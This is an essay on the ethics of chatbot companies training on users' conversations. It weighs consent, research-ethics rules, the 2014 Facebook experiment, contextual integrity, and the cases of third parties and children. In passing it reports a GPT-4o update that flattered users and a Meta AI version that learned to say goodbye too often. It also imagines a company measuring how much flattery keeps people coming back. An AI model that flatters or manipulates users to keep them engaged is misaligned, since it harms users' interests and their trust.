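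Someone who doesn't know about an offer can't accept it, and Solove writes that inaction "signifies nothing". Defenders can reply that most people would have agreed if the company had asked. Even if that's true, users can still object to not being asked, just as a neighbour who would happily have lent you her car can object if you took it without asking.

It is also hard to see the conversations as something users give in exchange for the service. OpenAI trains by default on the chats of people who pay for its Plus and Pro plans, and people on the free plan can opt out and still use the chatbot for free. The opt-out makes the arrangement fairer, but it also means that users don't owe OpenAI their conversations in return for access.

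Whether everyone gains depends on what the company wants to learn. Meyer's chapter in *The Cambridge Handbook of Consumer Privacy* (2018) generally defends companies that study their customers, but it includes an uncomfortable example. The chief executive of the casino company Caesars wanted to know whether gamblers would notice if slot machines kept 7% of their money instead of 5%. Gamblers played both kinds of machine equally often, so Caesars raised the share to 7% throughout its casinos. A chatbot company could similarly study conversations to find out how much flattery keeps people coming back.

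### Informed consent in 2022 and 2026

The informed-consent view sets a higher standard, which comes largely from medicine and research ethics. A company that wants to use a person's words for its own purposes should tell her what it plans to do, make sure she understands, leave her free to refuse, and let her change her mind. Here is how two ChatGPT users would fare by this standard, one from the month after the launch and one from late 2026.

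| Condition | December 2022 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Poor: the opening screens mentioned review by trainers, but not training on chats or a way to refuse | Good for people who look: OpenAI's help pages cover training and human access |
| Understanding | Unlikely, since "improve our systems" could mean almost anything | Doubtful for many: in two earlier British surveys, most people did not know they could refuse |
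| Free choice | Limited: the screens offered no choice except not using ChatGPT | Good for people who know about the switch, since they keep the service |
| Withdrawal | The screens offered none | Partial: users can exclude new chats and delete stored ones, but can't remove what a model has learned |

The 2022 user's consent fails nearly every criterion. She was under little pressure, though, because ChatGPT was a novelty and few people yet needed a chatbot for work or study. Whether the 2026 user's consent is sufficient depends on what she knows. If she has read the help page and left training on because she wants to help, her consent is about as good as most people ever give online. Another user with the same settings may not know that OpenAI trains on chats, and OpenAI can't tell the two apart from their settings.

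Critics of this view say it requires the impossible. Nobody at OpenAI knew in December 2022 exactly which later models the chats would help train, and Solove argues that even experts can't fully understand what algorithms will do with personal data. Requests for consent also take people's time. The legal scholar Corren wants regulators to count that burden when they write rules, much as they already count the cost of regulation to companies.

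But people can consent without knowing every detail. Meyer defends "broad consent", in which a person agrees to a kind of use before the specifics are known. Medical researchers already use it for stored tissue samples. She suggests that companies put their research terms in a separate document and require customers to pass a short quiz on it. A chatbot company could quiz users on whether a person might read their chats and whether opting out later would undo any training already done on them. More than a third of Malki and colleagues' participants were wrong about the second point.

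If each of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users spent one minute on such a quiz, they would spend 15 million hours in total, but each user would need to take it only once.

Companies have asked for more explicit consent before. In late 2016 the note-taking service Evernote announced that selected employees could read users' notes to check its machine learning, unless users opted out. It planned to choose notes at random and remove names, much as OpenAI now tries to remove personal details before human review. After users protested, Evernote quickly changed the policy so that employees could read notes for this purpose only if users opted in.

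### Why research-ethics rules seldom apply

Tran and colleagues needed a university review board's approval to survey 300 adults about ChatGPT, but OpenAI needed no such approval to train on those adults' conversations.

The difference comes from the Common Rule, the main set of American regulations on research with human subjects. It grew out of the work of a national commission in the 1970s, whose Belmont Report set out three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Researchers covered by the rule normally need informed consent and approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that weighs a study's risks against its benefits. Three limits keep most companies outside it:

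- **Federal involvement.** According to HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), published by the US health department, the rule covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates. A company using its own money is usually exempt.
- **Purpose.** "Research" means a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". Improving one's own product doesn't count, even if the company does exactly what a researcher would do.
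- **Identity.** When researchers only obtain data, without interacting with people or changing what they see, the rule applies only to private information whose source they can readily identify. Federal guidance excludes coded data if the researchers have agreed never to see the key.

So even a federally funded researcher might not need the cello teacher's consent to study her message about her broken wrist once software had removed her name. The researcher couldn't readily identify her, although the teacher's colleagues could.

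Metcalf and Crawford (2017) argue that the distinction between research and practice, on which these rules rest, doesn't carry over cleanly from medicine to data science. OpenAI's replay tests, for example, served as ordinary quality control, but the company also published general findings about how to predict misbehaviour.

Meyer expects that extending the Common Rule to companies would backfire, because companies could avoid the rule by calling their studies quality improvement and not publishing them. The public would then know even less. She recommends that companies instead set up their own review boards, including outside ethicists and ordinary users, who can notice what insiders take for granted. In 2022, for example, an outside member might have asked OpenAI what "improve our systems" meant. But these boards usually only advise, and management makes the final decision.

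### The Facebook experiment

In July 2014 the journal *PNAS* published Verma's *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* about a paper it had printed the month before. The paper, by a Facebook researcher and two colleagues with ties to Cornell University, described an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in January 2012. Verma, the journal's editor, wrote that Facebook may not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

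For one week, Facebook hid some posts containing positive words from one group's News Feeds and some posts containing negative words from another's. Each such post had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being left out whenever the user loaded the feed. Comparison groups lost a similar share of posts at random. People who saw fewer positive posts then used fewer positive words, but the drop was only about one word in every thousand they wrote.

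The effect was tiny but the outcry was enormous, and Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* traces it to two complaints: users had agreed to nothing beyond Facebook's standard terms, and the study had received no meaningful outside ethical review. Cornell's IRB had decided the project was outside its programme because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. In *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, Grimmelmann (2015) calls this kind of arrangement "IRB laundering", in which a regulated institution avoids review by leaving enough of the work to an unregulated one. He has also argued that a Maryland law extends the Common Rule to companies, according to Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board*.

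The researchers claimed that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy. But Kuhs (2016) reports in *Need for Informed Consent in the Age of Ubiquitous Human Testing* that the policy did not mention research until four months after the experiment. Meyer replies that the policy did allow Facebook to use data to keep its products safe, though she calls standard terms "close to morally irrelevant" because virtually nobody reads them. If she is right, chatbot companies can't rely on standard terms for moral justification either.

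### Is a public release an experiment on people?

Meyer (2015), in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, instead bases her defence on what she calls the "A/B illusion", people's tendency to be more suspicious of a company that randomly gives customers one of two versions than of a company that gives everyone an untested version.

In one of Meyer's examples, a chief executive wonders whether employees would save more for retirement if a letter told them what their peers save. The executive could send everyone the old letter or everyone the new one, and nobody would demand the employees' consent. Sending each letter to a random half of them would show which works better. Meyer thinks it makes no sense to object only to the random version, since every employee would have received one of the letters anyway.

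This argument is persuasive in the case of OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, which the company tested on a small number of users before releasing it to everyone. Anyone troubled by the small test should be far more troubled by the full release. The test would have protected people if OpenAI had measured flattery and listened to its expert testers.

But the argument works only if each version is acceptable on its own and there is no good evidence that one is worse. It is also an argument for testing a product on people, which is different from keeping what they write. An employer comparing two letters needs to know only how much each group saved, but when OpenAI trains a chatbot on the tenant's conversation, it uses what she said about her landlord. Meyer herself similarly distinguishes the ethics of changing people's environment from the ethics of collecting data about them, and she thinks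 privacy concerns are most acute when human investigators watch people directly.

ChatGPT's release was partly an experiment, since OpenAI wanted to learn from what the public did with it. It was more open than Facebook's experiment, which secretly altered a service people already relied on, because ChatGPT's users chose to try something labelled a "research preview". OpenAI was less open about how it would later use their conversations.

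Researchers disagree about whether the public dislikes experiments. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, report that people can object to an experiment comparing two policies even when they accept both. *Critical Condition*, by Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn, concludes that people dislike a corporate experiment no more than they dislike the worst policy it tests. Either result would explain some of the anger at Facebook, but neither shows whether that anger was justified.

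### Does the information stay where it belongs?

A different test comes from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that sharing information should fit the norms of the setting. Tran and colleagues list five things that matter: the kind of information, whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, and the conditions under which it is sent.

When the tenant describes her dispute to a chatbot, she is doing roughly what she would do with an adviser, who needs the landlord's name and the amount he owes to help her. If a contractor later reads the conversation to grade the chatbot's style, the information reaches a new recipient for a new purpose. The theory can therefore explain what was wrong with Lee Luda without relying on what anyone had clicked. The chatbot's maker gave strangers messages that people had written to their partners. The theory also explains why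 some sharing needs no special permission, as when a doctor consults a specialist.

Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity is harder to apply to chatbots because people haven't settled the norms for using them. A chatbot can resemble an adviser, a diary or a search engine, and companies have long learned from people's searches. There is also a danger that a practice becomes normal just because companies keep doing it. Nissenbaum's answer is to judge a new practice by whether it serves the purposes and values of the setting, but people can disagree about those too.

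Tran and colleagues' experiment seems to count against the theory, because neither the recipient nor the purpose detectably changed how people rated the sharing of their chats. But other answers in the same survey give it some support. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants' average willingness to have their chat history used was 48 for improving search results and 27 for making their social media posts more popular. They may have cared less about popular posts, but where the data went probably mattered to some of them.

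### Can individuals manage this by consenting?

In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, Solove (2013) argues that individuals can't protect their privacy one decision at a time. In a summary of the article, he explains that too many organisations collect data for anyone to deal with each separately, and that harm often comes from combining facts that seemed harmless when people shared them.

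Solon Barocas and Nissenbaum add that refusing may not protect a person from what a company learns about people like her. They call this the "tyranny of the minority", because a few people's willingness to share can affect everyone who resembles them. Similarly, if the tenant opts out, OpenAI can still learn from other tenants how to write to landlords, and the chatbot she uses will be shaped by what they approved of.

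In his later article, Solove suggests that the law should treat most consent to data use as "murky": enough to give a company a weak and limited permission, which a regulator could overrule. The company would also have four duties. Applied to chatbots, they might mean the following:

| Duty | What it might require |
|---|---|
| Obtain consent appropriately | Tell new users about training before they start, without steering them towards a choice |
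| Respect reasonable expectations | Don't train on messages that people wrote for some other purpose |
| Be loyal | Don't use people's conversations to build a chatbot that exploits them |
| Avoid unreasonable risk | Limit how long chats are kept and who can read them |

These duties would protect people who never open the settings, but someone other than the user would have to decide which risks are unreasonable. Many people would resent that. Seymour and colleagues cite a study in which participants could hand their consent decisions to a third party, and about half still wanted to decide for themselves.

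Part of Solove's argument is also weaker for chatbots than for the web as a whole, because a person may visit thousands of websites but use only two or three chatbots. Asking her one clear question about each chatbot would not overwhelm her. His point that people can't foresee what will happen to their data applies just as much to chatbots. Together, these points support giving users a real choice and limiting what a company may do after a user says yes.

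### Are users doing unpaid work?

In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues argue that technology companies treat data as a by-product of people's leisure when it is often the result of useful work. A few large companies can get it for free because individual users have little bargaining power. Treating it as labour would mean paying users for it, and perhaps letting them bargain together through something like a union.

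The comparison with paid workers is strongest when users correct a chatbot. Reviewers on Project Lily reportedly earn more than $50 an hour to judge ChatGPT's answers. When the tenant explained why the first letter was no good and asked for a shorter one, she did some of the same work for free. She was also better placed than any reviewer to know what she wanted.

But she was doing it to get her letter, and she would have done it even if OpenAI had deleted the conversation immediately afterwards. Many activities produce something useful for others without becoming jobs. For example, a regular customer whose complaints improve a restaurant doesn't expect a share of the profits.

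The payments might also be small. If conversations account for 1% of the value of a $1 trillion company, the invented figure used earlier, each weekly user's equal share would be a single payment of about $11. A union could still win users other things, such as a say in how the company uses their chats. But offering money may make those who most need it feel pressed to sell their most private conversations. And payment doesn't replace consent, so sending the tenant $11 afterwards wouldn't make up for never having told her.

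### People in someone else's conversation

A landlord whose tenant discusses him with a chatbot may have no account, have accepted no terms and get no help from the chatbot, so the exchange view hardly applies to him. The informed-consent view has a different difficulty, because OpenAI can't ask for his permission without revealing that his tenant has been discussing him.

She should be free to mention him without his consent. People have always asked friends and advisers for help with other people, and they couldn't do so if everyone mentioned had a veto. Contextual integrity handles this case best because it separates her request for advice from the company's later use of what she said. She had a good reason to tell the chatbot his name and how much he owed, but the company doesn't need either to train a model on letter-writing.

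A company should therefore try to remove or replace details about third parties even when the user has agreed to training. If this would ruin the example, as with a long account of a friend's illness, it is better to leave the conversation out. The company would then lose some data about family and health problems, subjects on which people badly need good advice.

### Children

A twelve-year-old may click "agree" without being able to judge what could happen to the conversation years later. In medical and university research, American rules usually require a parent's permission as well as the agreement of any child old enough to give it. For chatbots, a parent's permission solves only part of the problem, because a teenager may be asking about her parents and shouldn't have to show them the chat to get its use approved.

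A chatbot trained only on adults might misunderstand how children ask for help, which is a serious reason to include some children's conversations. It justifies a small collection with proper safeguards much better than it justifies training by default. A company could recruit families, explain the project to both parent and child, and let the child withdraw stored conversations on reaching adulthood.

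Until then, excluding children is the safer default. A company loses a training example if it wrongly leaves out a useful conversation, but a child may have permanently given up something she didn't understand if the company wrongly includes hers.

### Contributors who shape other people's chatbots

A person who gives a thumbs up may think she is only thanking the chatbot, but she is also helping to decide how it will talk to strangers. For example, an experimental version of Meta AI learned from users' heart reactions to say goodbye too often. None of those users had agreed to influence how the chatbot talks to others, and the people who received the goodbyes had not chosen them to do so.

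Better consent from contributors would solve only half of this problem, because contributors can't agree on behalf of future users. That would be true even if the company added a note beside the button, such as "Your rating may affect how the chatbot answers other people," and every contributor read it and agreed. Research-ethics rules don't help either. Meyer points out that under the Common Rule, IRBs should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings.

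Opting out can even make the problem slightly worse, because people who keep their conversations private also give up their influence over the chatbot they use. A company could avoid making users choose between privacy and influence by asking a random sample of them what they want, without training on their private chats.

Users whose data trains a chatbot also influence the answers other people get. Some compare this to ordinary consumer taste, since people who buy sweet cereal affect what shops sell to everyone else. The comparison is fair for a chatbot's tone, but less convincing when the chatbot gives moral or political advice to hundreds of millions of people. On those questions, fairness depends on whose views the company counts and whether it explains how it uses them, as well as on whether each contributor agreed.

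### What evidence could settle

Several of these disagreements are partly about facts. The exchange view assumes that most people would allow training if they understood it. The trial of default settings proposed earlier could test this if new users were told the consequences before choosing.

A trial of Meyer's quiz could show whether people can understand the main consequences after a minute's explanation, and so whether Solove is too pessimistic about consent to this particular use. A company could also train one model on conversations from volunteers and another on an equal number collected by default. If the two performed equally well, it would be harder to argue that better chatbots require a default that many people don't know about.

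An experiment cannot settle whether users' consent is morally sufficient. If 90% of ChatGPT's weekly users would agree to let OpenAI train on their chats, about 90 million would not, and some of them would never find the setting to opt out. A defender of the exchange might accept that as a minor drawback of making models safer and more useful. Someone who holds the informed-consent view would say OpenAI should have asked those people first, even if training on their chats improved the models without harming them.
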